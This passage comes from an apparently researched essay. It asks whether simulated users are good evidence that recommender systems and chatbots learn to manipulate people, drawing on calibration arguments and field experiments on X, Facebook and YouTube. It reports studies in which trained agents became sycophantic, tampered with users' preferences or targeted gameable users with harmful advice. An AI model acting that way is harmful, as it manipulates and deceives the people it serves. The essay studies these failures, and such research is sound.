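Since then, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has trained chatbots on feedback that 1,500 real people gave to various chatbots in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them compared two models trained on this feedback with an untrained version and one that used a description of the participant. On scales from 1 to 10, training raised sycophancy by 0.5 points and "relationship-seeking", or behaving like a friend rather than a tool, by 0.6. People gave higher ratings to responses with more of either trait. With length and other traits held constant, an extra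 point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100.

Real ratings therefore changed chatbots in the same direction that Williams and Carroll found, but much less. Most of the difference probably comes from the users, since the simulated users were designed to reward harmful replies.

### Where simulated users differ from people

Kirk and colleagues also ran their whole experiment with simulated participants. Each real participant had talked to all four chatbots side by side and ranked them without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each of these people, using their demographics, values and what they had said they wanted from AI.

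The simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in the same overall order as the real participants did, but they were much worse at predicting individual preferences. They picked a particular person's favourite 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. People's own numerical ratings identified the chatbot they had ranked first 69 per cent of the time, so participants' inconsistency explains only part of the simulator's errors. The order of the conversations in the simulator's input also affected the results, although it was random. The chatbot whose conversation came first won 45 per cent of the time, and the one whose conversation came last won 7 per cent.

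Simulated users were also more sycophantic than real users, who hardly ever flattered the chatbot. Their messages averaged 3.4 for sycophancy on the ten-point scale, compared with 1.2 for real users. The chatbot was more sycophantic than the real users it talked to but less sycophantic than the simulated ones.

To see how each side influenced the other, Kirk and colleagues predicted each side's score at a given turn from both sides' earlier scores. The table shows how much higher one side scored after the other had scored a point higher:

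| Trait and direction | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, user to chatbot | 0.15 | −0.08 |
| Sycophancy, chatbot to user | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Relationship-seeking, user to chatbot | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Relationship-seeking, chatbot to user | 0.07 | −0.02 (not significant) |

In conversations with real users, flattery by either the user or the chatbot led to more flattery by the other, but the chatbot became less sycophantic after simulated users flattered it.

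For manipulation, the rows from chatbot to user matter most, because an agent can exploit only the changes it can cause. Simulated users responded to flattery much as people did, but they were friendly throughout and did not become friendlier when the chatbot did. If these associations are causal, a chatbot trained on such users might never learn that befriending people changes how they behave. Simulations can therefore hide manipulative strategies as well as exaggerate them.

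Similar problems appear when chatbots do practical tasks for users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark. The chatbot's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations underestimated the chatbot's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

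*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from the same benchmark. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They complained less when something went wrong, and many gave higher ratings than people did. A chatbot trained on them would meet too little resistance and might not be penalized for tactics that would annoy real users.

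Williams and Carroll defend their manipulation experiments by arguing that the results need only a small minority of people to give the kind of feedback they simulated. This is reasonable when simulated users only give one-off approval, since some people surely do reward a chatbot for encouraging a bad habit. The argument would be weaker for an experiment on lasting persuasion, which would also need the simulated users to change their minds at a realistic rate and for realistic reasons.

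### Training better imitators

The simulated users described so far are general-purpose models following a prompt, but several groups have trained models specifically to imitate people. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that most such training teaches models to copy superficial habits. A model might learn that someone uses a lot of emojis but miss that she is angry about a policy. The HUMANLM method trains the simulator to describe a person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating before it writes a reply. A second language model rewards descriptions that fit what the person actually wrote.

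The method beat the best alternative by an average of 16.3 per cent across six datasets, which include book reviews, political comments and emails. But absolute scores were low. The simulator averaged 13.2 out of 100 for matching the content of people's real replies, compared with 9.5 for the same model without training. In a live test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post, then compared their reply with simulated ones. About 56 per cent called the new simulator's version mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45 per cent for the best alternative.

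*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that matching the one recorded reply is the wrong goal, because a person could say many different things in the same situation. Its method, Turing-RL, shows a judge model the person's earlier messages, the real reply and a simulated one. The simulator earns more reward when the judge is more inclined to think the simulated reply is the real one. The reward stops rising at 5 on the judge's seven-point scale, because in early trials the simulator had learned to write replies that seemed "more human" than the real ones.

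In a test with 360 human judges, those shown a real and a simulated reply to a chatbot picked the simulated one as real 57 per cent of the time. For Reddit comments the figure was 50 per cent, so they could not tell the difference. But a reply can seem plausible for a particular person and still differ from what she would have said. One version of the chat simulator scored only 4.7 out of 100 for similarity to the real replies.

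In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called DITTO on written criticism as well as scores. They tested it on ten tasks, such as working out what a character knows, reproducing a student's mistakes in mathematics and playing a literary character. DITTO has only 8 billion parameters, but it beat GPT-5.4 on six of the tasks. None of the tasks tests whether an argument that would change a person's view also changes the simulator's.

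### Does matching replies mean matching persuasion?

A simulator can reproduce most of what people say and still be useless for studying persuasion. If four in five people keep their view after reading an argument, a simulator that never changes its view would match 80 per cent of them, but no chatbot could persuade it. The replies used for training also come mostly from ordinary conversations, so they contain little evidence about how people would react to a chatbot that has learned to flatter or mislead them. Platforms have much the same problem when they use old logs to evaluate an untested recommender.

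The direct test of a simulator is to measure how people's views change and check whether it predicts those changes. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, did this with 391 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their views again. Each of six language models simulated every participant, given the person's demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and starting view, along with the same comments.

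When given people's real starting views, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in either direction. Their predictions of individual people's final views were wrong by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points. These fairly small errors are weak evidence that the models can predict changes in view, because many people did not change theirs, and a simulator that repeated each person's starting view would often have been right as well. When the models had to guess the starting views from a person's profile, their predictions of the final views failed too.

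The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. An agent would learn different things from the two patterns, even if the average change were the same. For example, imagine a person who moves two points with a probability of 10 per cent after each message, and a simulated user who moves one point with a probability of 20 per cent. Both move 0.2 points per message on average. The chances of having moved them after five messages are:

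| Distance moved | Person | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| At least one point | 41% | 67% |
| At least two points | 41% | 26% |

The simulated user would be too easy to persuade if the agent were rewarded for small shifts, and too hard to persuade if it were rewarded for large ones.

The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. People disagreed with one another much more than the models did. A chatbot trained on users simulated by these models could learn to use arguments that persuade language models but not people.

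*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found the same weakness in a larger set of arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the author's mind and one that hadn't. Eight language models, playing the author, judged each reply separately. They were right 54 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even a perfect simulator might not reach 100 per cent, because some unmarked replies may have gone unread or changed the author's mind only slightly.

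The choice of model largely determined how easily the simulated author was persuaded. The reported error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80 per cent of all replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 per cent, while the real authors had accepted exactly half. The same chatbot could therefore seem highly persuasive or not very persuasive, depending on which model simulated the user.

The models also responded to different features of an argument than people did. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new content, but the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A chatbot trained to persuade the models might therefore learn to cite experts even where an emotional appeal would work better on people. Researchers who used the simulation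 to identify manipulative tactics to guard against could then miss the emotional ones.

These comparisons cover a single round of reading, whereas a chatbot can adjust its next message to how the user reacted to the last. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) therefore compares a simulated target with people who stated how strongly they believed a claim after every turn of a conversation. According to the paper, earlier work mostly judged simulated targets by how persuasion went inside the simulation, but if a target does not change its beliefs as people do, studying it reveals only quirks of the simulator. Measuring beliefs at every turn shows how a change builds up during a conversation, but researchers would have to ask the same people again weeks later to find out whether it lasts.

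## How to test a simulation's conclusions

A simulation of manipulation can support three kinds of conclusion. The weakest is that an agent can learn to change its users' preferences to get more reward, and one sound example is enough to show this. A stronger conclusion is that agents do this under stated conditions, which an experimenter can support only by varying those conditions. The strongest is that a recommender on a given platform will do it. To support this, the experimenter has to match the simulated users to the platform's real ones and then correctly predict something that wasn't used in the matching.

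Sparr makes only a weak claim in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, disclaiming any proof that tampering is happening now or that current systems could do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise accept that their simulation shows little about how tampering would appear in a real setting, but they also urge significant caution in deploying such recommenders on real platforms. The mere possibility of a serious harm can justify caution, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is.

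Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, make almost the same distinction for simulated societies of language models. They separate exploratory probes, claims about mechanisms and claims about policy, and ask for stricter checks at each successive level. They argue that even a probe should not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.

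### Repeating the run

The easiest check is to train the agent again with different random seeds. If it tampers in five runs out of five, the true rate could still be as low as 55 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Thirty out of thirty would put the rate above 90 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose agent tampered every time, do not report how many times they trained it.

If a result appears in only a few runs, or if users' preferences shift in a different direction each time, the experiment shows that tampering can occur but not that it is a typical outcome of training.

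Running more seeds will not expose a programming error, because every run contains it. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for simulating recommenders, points out that such simulations can produce plausible but wrong numbers without any error message. The best protection is for another team to rebuild the simulation from its published description. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports doing this for two studies. Both had detailed descriptions, but reproducing the main findings still took months of trial and error, and seemingly minor choices in the code often changed the results substantially.

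One of those choices reversed a conclusion. In a 2018 simulation, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt tested whether recommenders make users' behaviour more alike than an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes would. They compared each user with the person whose tastes the algorithm currently estimated to be most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes instead, which changed one line of code among hundreds. With the original pairing, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did, but with the new pairing, two standard algorithms made them less alike. Both sets of results were averaged over 400 trials, so chance does not explain the difference.

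Studies of manipulation have the same risk, because there are also several reasonable ways to measure "preference shift". If users count as manipulated under one measure but not another, the experimenter has to justify the choice of measure.

### Varying the settings

Changing one setting at a time can miss the conditions that give an agent an incentive to tamper. Suppose that Kasirzadeh and Evans's strong-left user has a ten-item session, and that each opposing item multiplies her probability of clicking on her own side's items by 1.02. The agent has no incentive to tamper, because the multiplier would have to exceed 1.083. Raising it to 1.055 is not enough. Extending the session to 30 items lowers the threshold to 1.026, which is still above 1.02. Making both changes creates an incentive, because 1.055 exceeds 1.026.

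The number of training runs grows quickly when settings are tested in combination. Five settings with four values each give 1,024 combinations, and running 30 seeds for each would take 30,720 training runs. That may be feasible when the simulated users are a few numbers and a rule, but it is hardly feasible when a language model writes every reply.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact as simulated people. None included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, and most relied on a single run. The review covers simulated societies rather than the manipulation of individual users, but much the same practical obstacles discourage such checks in both.

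When the simulated users are language models, even the layout of a prompt is a setting that can change the results. Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both received the same description of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test of the layout with DeepSeek alone would have missed the effect.

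A simulation's result can change between conditions without discrediting the simulation. Ye and colleagues call a finding "scope-limited" if it depends on conditions that matter in the world being modelled, and "implementation-sensitive" if it depends on details that should not matter. A tampering result that disappears in short sessions is scope-limited, and the experimenter can simply state the limit. A result that disappears when the users' profiles change from prose to bullet points is implementation-sensitive, and is poor evidence about anything except the model.

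### Swapping the belief rule

An experimenter should also rerun the simulation with a different rule for how users' preferences change, one with at least as much support from human evidence. For example, the experimenter could replace Kasirzadeh and Evans's backfire rule with mere exposure, under which users come to like whatever they see. The agent would then have little reason to show left-wing users right-wing items, because it could make them more partisan by showing them the left-wing items they already prefer. The simulation would still support the conclusion that users become more partisan, but not that the agent gives up clicks to make them so.

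The swap is informative only if everything else stays the same, but the two political simulations differ in other ways too. Winecoff and colleagues describe a similar problem in four simulations of "filter bubbles", the narrowing of what users see. Two of the studies attribute the narrowing to the algorithms, and the other two to users' own preferences and behaviour. But some of the studies measure whether each user's choices become narrower over time, while others measure whether users become more like one another. Recommendations might reduce the first kind of narrowing and increase the second, so the studies' findings may not conflict.

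The choice model needs the same treatment. In *Recommendation System Simulations*, Chaney (2021) recommends borrowing models that economists and marketing researchers have already tested. She favours "satisficing", in which users take the first item that meets their minimum standard. That standard may depend on what the platform has shown them. If so, an agent might get more clicks by lowering users' standards without changing their tastes. This strategy cannot appear in a simulation with the usual choice models.

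### Adding outside influences

Most simulated users see content only through the recommender. Chaney argues that this greatly exaggerates the recommender's effect, because real people also search, talk to friends and visit other sites. She cites an estimate that at least 75 per cent of product browsing on Amazon would probably occur without recommendations. The figure may be much lower for a feed in which an algorithm ranks everything, but it is unlikely to be zero.

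Outside influences can remove the agent's incentive to tamper. Showing the strong-left user one opposing item loses the agent 0.3 expected clicks but raises her later click probability by 2.2 percentage points at the simulation's average multiplier. Over the next 29 items, that increase adds 0.64 clicks. If other influences erased 5 per cent of the remaining change with each new item, it would add 0.34 clicks, barely more than the 0.3 lost. At 10 per cent, it would add 0.21, and the agent would do better not to tamper.

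Kasirzadeh and Evans leave to future work simulating users whose preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Adding such outside influence is a check on a simulation, which fails if a plausible amount makes the manipulative behaviour disappear. Random noise in users' clicks is a separate problem because it can hide a small gain from the learner even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

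### A calibration example

Unlike the checks so far, calibration requires data from people because it compares how much simulated users and real people change.

Consider the strong-right user, who clicks on right-wing items with probability 0.4 and on left-wing items with probability 0.1. Showing her a left-wing item therefore costs the agent 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose the item raises her probability of clicking on right-wing items by δ, and that h items remain, counting this one. The agent gains δ on each of the other h − 1 items, so tampering pays only if

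δ > 0.3/(h − 1).

With 30 items left, the required rise is 1.03 percentage points per opposing item.

For comparison, the roughly 700 opposing messages in Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment moved Republicans 0.12 to 0.60 points to the right on a seven-point scale. If every message contributed equally, each moved them 0.00017 to 0.00086 points.

These are points on an opinion survey, not clicks. To convert them, assume that each point to the right raises the probability of clicking on a right-wing item by 10 percentage points. This is a generous figure. If the simulation's strong-left and strong-right users sit at opposite ends of the scale, their probabilities of clicking on right-wing items differ by 30 percentage points over six scale points, or 5 per point. With the generous figure, one message raises the click probability by 0.0017 percentage points on the low estimate and 0.0086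 on the high one:

| Items remaining | Required rise per opposing item (percentage points) | Low estimate (0.0017) | High estimate (0.0086) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.03 | Too small | Too small |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | Too small | Too small |
| 5,000 | 0.0060 | Too small | Large enough |
| 20,000 | 0.0015 | Large enough | Large enough |

The conclusion for 30 items does not depend on the conversion. Even on the high estimate, one point on the survey scale would have to raise the click probability by about 1,200 percentage points, which is impossible. The conclusion also does not depend much on the assumption that every message contributes equally. If the first ten messages had produced the whole 0.60-point effect, each would have added 0.6 percentage points, which is still too little. The average rise in the simulation, 2.2 points, is about 250 to 1,300 times the converted human effect.

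Over longer horizons, whether tampering is worthwhile for the agent depends on the assumptions. It becomes worthwhile at about 3,500 items on the high estimate and 17,500 on the low one, and halving the conversion factor doubles both numbers. Someone who scrolls past 100 items a day would see 3,500 in five weeks and 17,500 in about six months. The change in their opinions would have to last that long, but Bail and colleagues measured it only at the end of the month of exposure.

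The discount factor also matters. At Kasirzadeh and Evans's value of 0.999, all future items together count for only as much as 999 present ones, so the rise would have to exceed 0.03 percentage points however long the session lasted. Neither estimate is that large. At 0.9999, only the high estimate would be large enough.

An incentive to manipulate users can also exist but be very small. With 20,000 items left to show, the best plan under the low estimate is to show 1,250 left-wing items first, which would gain the agent about 27 clicks on top of the 8,000 it could expect anyway.

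These estimates are for Republicans, and the evidence for backfire is generally weak, so the true value of δ may be zero for many users. On this evidence, the simulation does not work as a forecast for sessions of 30 items, but it still shows that an agent can learn to tamper when δ is large enough.

### Predicting an untried policy

A simulation with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any data. Larooij and Törnberg quote John von Neumann, who joked that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make its trunk wiggle with a fifth. The final check is therefore whether the simulation can predict how users will behave under a policy that the experimenter did not use to set the parameters.

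Researchers could test a simulation by fitting its users to records from a platform's existing feed, publishing a forecast for a different feed, and then randomly assigning real people to one or the other. The simulation fails if it gets the size or direction of the change under the new feed wrong, even if it fits the old records well. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues passed a version of this test when their learned model forecast how preferences would develop under random recommendations, but their users were simulated.

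The forecast has to be about the quantity the simulation is meant to study. Larooij and Törnberg use the term "operational validity" for a model that is accurate enough for its intended purpose. They complain that researchers simulate social media to study the effects of algorithms, but then check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. In their review, 15 of the 35 studies relied entirely on such subjective judgements. In a study of manipulation, the relevant quantity is how much people change after seeing particular content. Even language models specially trained to simulate users may not reproduce that change.

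Even predicting what people choose is hard. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) combined 14 choice models with five recommendation algorithms and compared the simulated choices of 2,461 people with the films they actually rated over two years. No combination picked even one of the right films in more than about 4 per cent of months, although the test was severe, with nearly 14,000 films to choose from. The simulations matched the mix of genres much better, but the choice model that most often picked the right films also most often gave the worst match on genres.

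Ungruh and colleagues also found that the choice model with the best average match on genres was the best for only 19 to 26 per cent of users, depending on the algorithm. Giving each user her own best model improved the match slightly. But they selected these models using the same two years of ratings, so the improvement does not show that the models would predict what people watch later.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns that good performance in a simulation does not guarantee good performance in the real world, but adds that simulations can catch problems before a system goes live. An agent that manipulates simulated users should therefore be investigated further, though one that does not may still manipulate real users, who may have weaknesses that the simulated ones lack.

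### When a simple model is enough

Many researchers would object that calibration misses the point of a simple model, which is to isolate one mechanism. Winecoff and colleagues compare a calibrated model with a simple one. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam, and adjusted its pumps to match measurements from the real bay. The model indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would cause great ecological damage. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation does not resemble any real city. It shows that people's preference for neighbours like themselves is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods, and its simplicity makes the cause easy to see.

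Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is a simple model like Schelling's. A few lines of algebra explain why their agent tampers and when it would stop, so the lack of realism doesn't undermine the conclusion that a recommender can gain by polarising its users. The lack of realism does matter when someone uses the model to estimate how common tampering is or how much it changes people, because those estimates depend on numbers the model leaves out.

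A simulation's conclusion also fails if it treats a possible cause as the actual one. Larooij and Törnberg note that simulations of this type offer sufficient explanations, not necessary ones, and that Schelling's model of segregation leaves out structural racism and discriminatory lending. Similarly, a simulated recommender that polarises its users does not show that real recommenders caused today's polarisation.

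Larooij and Törnberg argue that simulations in which language models play the users are too complicated to isolate a mechanism and too poorly calibrated to stand in for real people. This fairly describes the studies they reviewed, but not every experiment. Williams and Carroll changed only the share of users who reward harmful advice, so they could attribute differences in the chatbot's behaviour to that share without knowing how the language model worked inside.

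### Is the result built in?

A more damaging objection is that experimenters find only what they built into the simulation. They write a rule that makes users exploitable, reward an agent for exploiting them, and then report that the agent exploited them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that they set up their own experiment this way.

The usual reply is that the experimenter builds in the opportunity, but the learner still has to discover it. The strength of this reply depends on the learner. If the convergence guarantee for Kasirzadeh and Evans's Q-learning fully applied, anyone could work out from the click probabilities and the polarisation rule that the agent would end up tampering, and training it would add nothing. Their state does not fully meet the guarantee's conditions, so the experiment does provide modest evidence that Q-learning can still find the strategy when they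 are not met.

Krueger and colleagues' experiments are much less open to the objection that a simulation's result is built into its environment. Their myopic learners had no reason to sacrifice present reward, but some did so once population-based training was added, which was not apparent from the payoffs alone. Agents trained differently behaved differently in the same environment, so the environment alone cannot have determined the result.

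An experimenter can answer the objection by making sure that the experiment could have produced the opposite result. One way is to train a comparison agent on users whose preferences never change. Another is to train several kinds of learner on the same users and report how many of them find the strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest repeating their experiment with deep Q-learning, which would be informative because deep Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge.

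## What evidence from real platforms adds

A simulated result carries over to a real platform only if four conditions hold. The recommender must be rewarded for engagement. Its horizon must be long enough for the reward gained from changing a user to exceed the reward lost while changing her. What people see must change them enough to affect their later engagement, and the learning algorithm must be able to detect that effect in the platform's data. Field experiments have measured how much feeds change opinions, and one large platform has published its scoring rule. Horizons are harder to determine because most platforms keep their designs confidential.

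### What deployed recommenders maximise

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its recommender's code in much detail, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. As X (2026) describes its "For You" feed, a neural network reads a user's past activity and predicts how likely she is to take each of 15 actions on a candidate post. The actions include liking the post, replying, lingering on it and blocking its author. The feed then ranks posts mainly by

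score = Σ weight × P(action),

where unwelcome actions such as blocking have negative weights.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply would get 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 from those two actions. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0.

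The feed is therefore optimized for engagement, but only with one post at a time. All 15 actions concern the post being scored, so a post does not score higher for making the user more likely to click on other posts next week. If Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated items were ranked this way, their strong-left user would never see a right-wing item ahead of a left-wing one.

One of the 15 actions, following an author, does have lasting effects, because the user will see more of that author's posts later. If following has a positive weight, the feed gets credit now for changing what she sees in future. The choice of weights could also lengthen the horizon. If X compared versions of its feed over several weeks and kept the weights that brought the most engagement, it would be selecting for long-term effects on users, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.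 X's description leaves out how the company chooses the weights.

Other companies have used RL with longer horizons. Facebook engineers released an RL toolkit called Horizon in 2018 and used it to decide which notifications to send. In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at YouTube described a recommender they had trained with REINFORCE and tested on live traffic. The reward for each recommendation was the user's total activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. That period is long enough for the recommender to learn that one video leads to another, but short for a change in someone's politics. These papers are too old to show what either company does now.

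### Switching the algorithm on and off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Besides the cut in like-minded content described earlier, they reduced reshared posts, removed political advertisements and replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises all the effects on political attitudes as null.

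But turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they paid active X users in the United States to stay on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

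Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy and news questions than those who stayed. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Switching also raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no significant effect on political attitudes. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation.

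The accounts people follow may explain the difference. The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, and they kept following such accounts after it was turned off. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not. A simulation that models only users' tastes would miss this, because the lasting change is partly in the list of accounts they follow.

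The result for switching the algorithmic feed on comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves. They may differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure, which might also explain some of the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off.

### Hostile posts and slanted videos

Other researchers have used browser extensions to rearrange posts before the user sees them, which doesn't require the platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under another title) tested this method on 1,256 X users. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days with an unchanged feed, users spent a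 week seeing either fewer or more of these posts.

On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that nearly reach zero. The extra posts also made people angrier and sadder while reading, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the change in warmth lasted.

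Stray and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative rankings, including ones that promoted constructive posts or added news. Taken together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

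*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that come closer to the popular story of a recommender that leads viewers to extremes. The researchers built a website that imitated YouTube and recruited 8,883 people across four experiments. In three of these, participants watched up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each from four recommendations. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version.

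The slant changed which videos people chose but rarely changed their opinions. These three experiments could detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and most results were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one experiment, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than one that stayed equally extreme.

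| Experiment | Time with the changed feed | Main effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes on average | Little or none on policy views |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | 2.1 to 2.5 degrees in warmth towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations on policy and news when switched on, none when switched off |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to 6 months | 1.5 degrees in the gap between the parties |

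If hostility changed by 2.1 degrees every week, it would change by about 55 degrees in six months. Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 degrees, which suggests that such effects level off quickly or fade. The comparison is rough, because the two teams changed different things and Stray's team could alter only desktop feeds, while most people use social media on their phones. Still, it counts against belief rules in which every exposure adds about as much as the last.

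### Could an agent learn from effects this small?

An agent gains from changing a user's opinion only if the change alters later engagement. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, seeing more or fewer hostile posts made no significant difference to likes, reposts or time spent on X. Hostile posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people whose feeds made them slightly less polarised spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, but less time on Facebook and Reddit. So there is little sign that users engage more with X when they become more hostile.

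These results can't rule out a gain large enough to matter. Users who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5 per cent of what they saw, compared with 4.5 per cent in the control group, a rise of about a fifth that was not statistically significant. In the earlier example of a 500-step session, a rise of less than 4 per cent was enough to make tampering worthwhile. The like rates also don't show whether people liked more posts because the posts were different or because they themselves had changed.

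A recommender trained on engagement will learn what people already want to watch much more easily than it will learn to change their opinions. In two of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the slanted recommendations had large effects on moderates' viewing time within a single sitting. Moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, and those who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less in the other. Any extra viewing caused by a new opinion would come later, when many other influences would also affect viewing time.

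Platforms do have enough users to detect such effects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experimenter needs about 15.7/d² people in each group:

| Difference (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.14 (engagement gain from X's algorithm) | 800 |
| 0.027 (Stray and colleagues' effect on polarisation) | 21,500 |
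| 0.01 | 157,000 |

The EU's category of very large platforms starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, so even the last row is feasible for platforms that large. But comparing two groups is easier than what the agent has to do. The agent must identify which of thousands of past recommendations made a user click more today, and it can do so only if those recommendations vary enough in its data.

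The time horizon is another obstacle. In the calibration based on Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment, provoking a partisan user did not become worthwhile until at least about 3,500 items. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so they would take about 22 days to see that many. An agent that counted rewards over 10 hours, the longest horizon in the 2019 YouTube paper, would miss the gain. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to an algorithm change, which also suggests horizons of months rather than hours.

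### Why neither result settles the matter

X's algorithm changed people's opinions in 2023, when its published scoring rule ranked posts by predicted engagement. The rule did not reward the feed for making anyone more conservative. The simplest explanation is that the feed promoted posts likely to get a reaction, and that these included more conservative posts. Posts on the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 on the chronological feed, and the share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher.

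A platform's owner could also promote one side deliberately, and the effect on users might look the same. Gauthier and colleagues note that their results may depend on the owner's preferences. A field experiment that randomly assigns people to a feed can measure how the feed affects them, but it doesn't explain why the feed promotes what it does.

A null result has the opposite weakness, because an experiment can miss an effect that is slow or confined to a few people. Suppose that one sitting of the kind Liu and colleagues tested moves a viewer by 0.002 on the policy scale, a tenth of the smallest shift they could reliably detect. A single-sitting experiment couldn't show whether these shifts would add up to 0.2 over 100 sittings or level off at 0.04 because 5 per cent of the accumulated change faded between sittings.

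Averages can also hide a susceptible minority. If 2 per cent of viewers moved by 0.5, half the length of the scale, and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small groups. Small groups matter especially for learned manipulation, because Williams and Carroll's chatbot learned to target gameable users who made up only 2 per cent of its audience.

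A null result for an existing feed is also weak evidence about a future one. If the feed ranks each post by the reaction it is expected to get, the experiment has tested a myopic recommender. An agent with a horizon of months might find sequences of posts that no current feed would show.

### Tests that could tell the difference

A platform could test for learned manipulation directly by comparing recommenders that differ only in their horizon:

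1. The platform trains several recommenders on the same data with the same engagement reward. Half of them count only the response to the present item, and the rest count rewards over several months.
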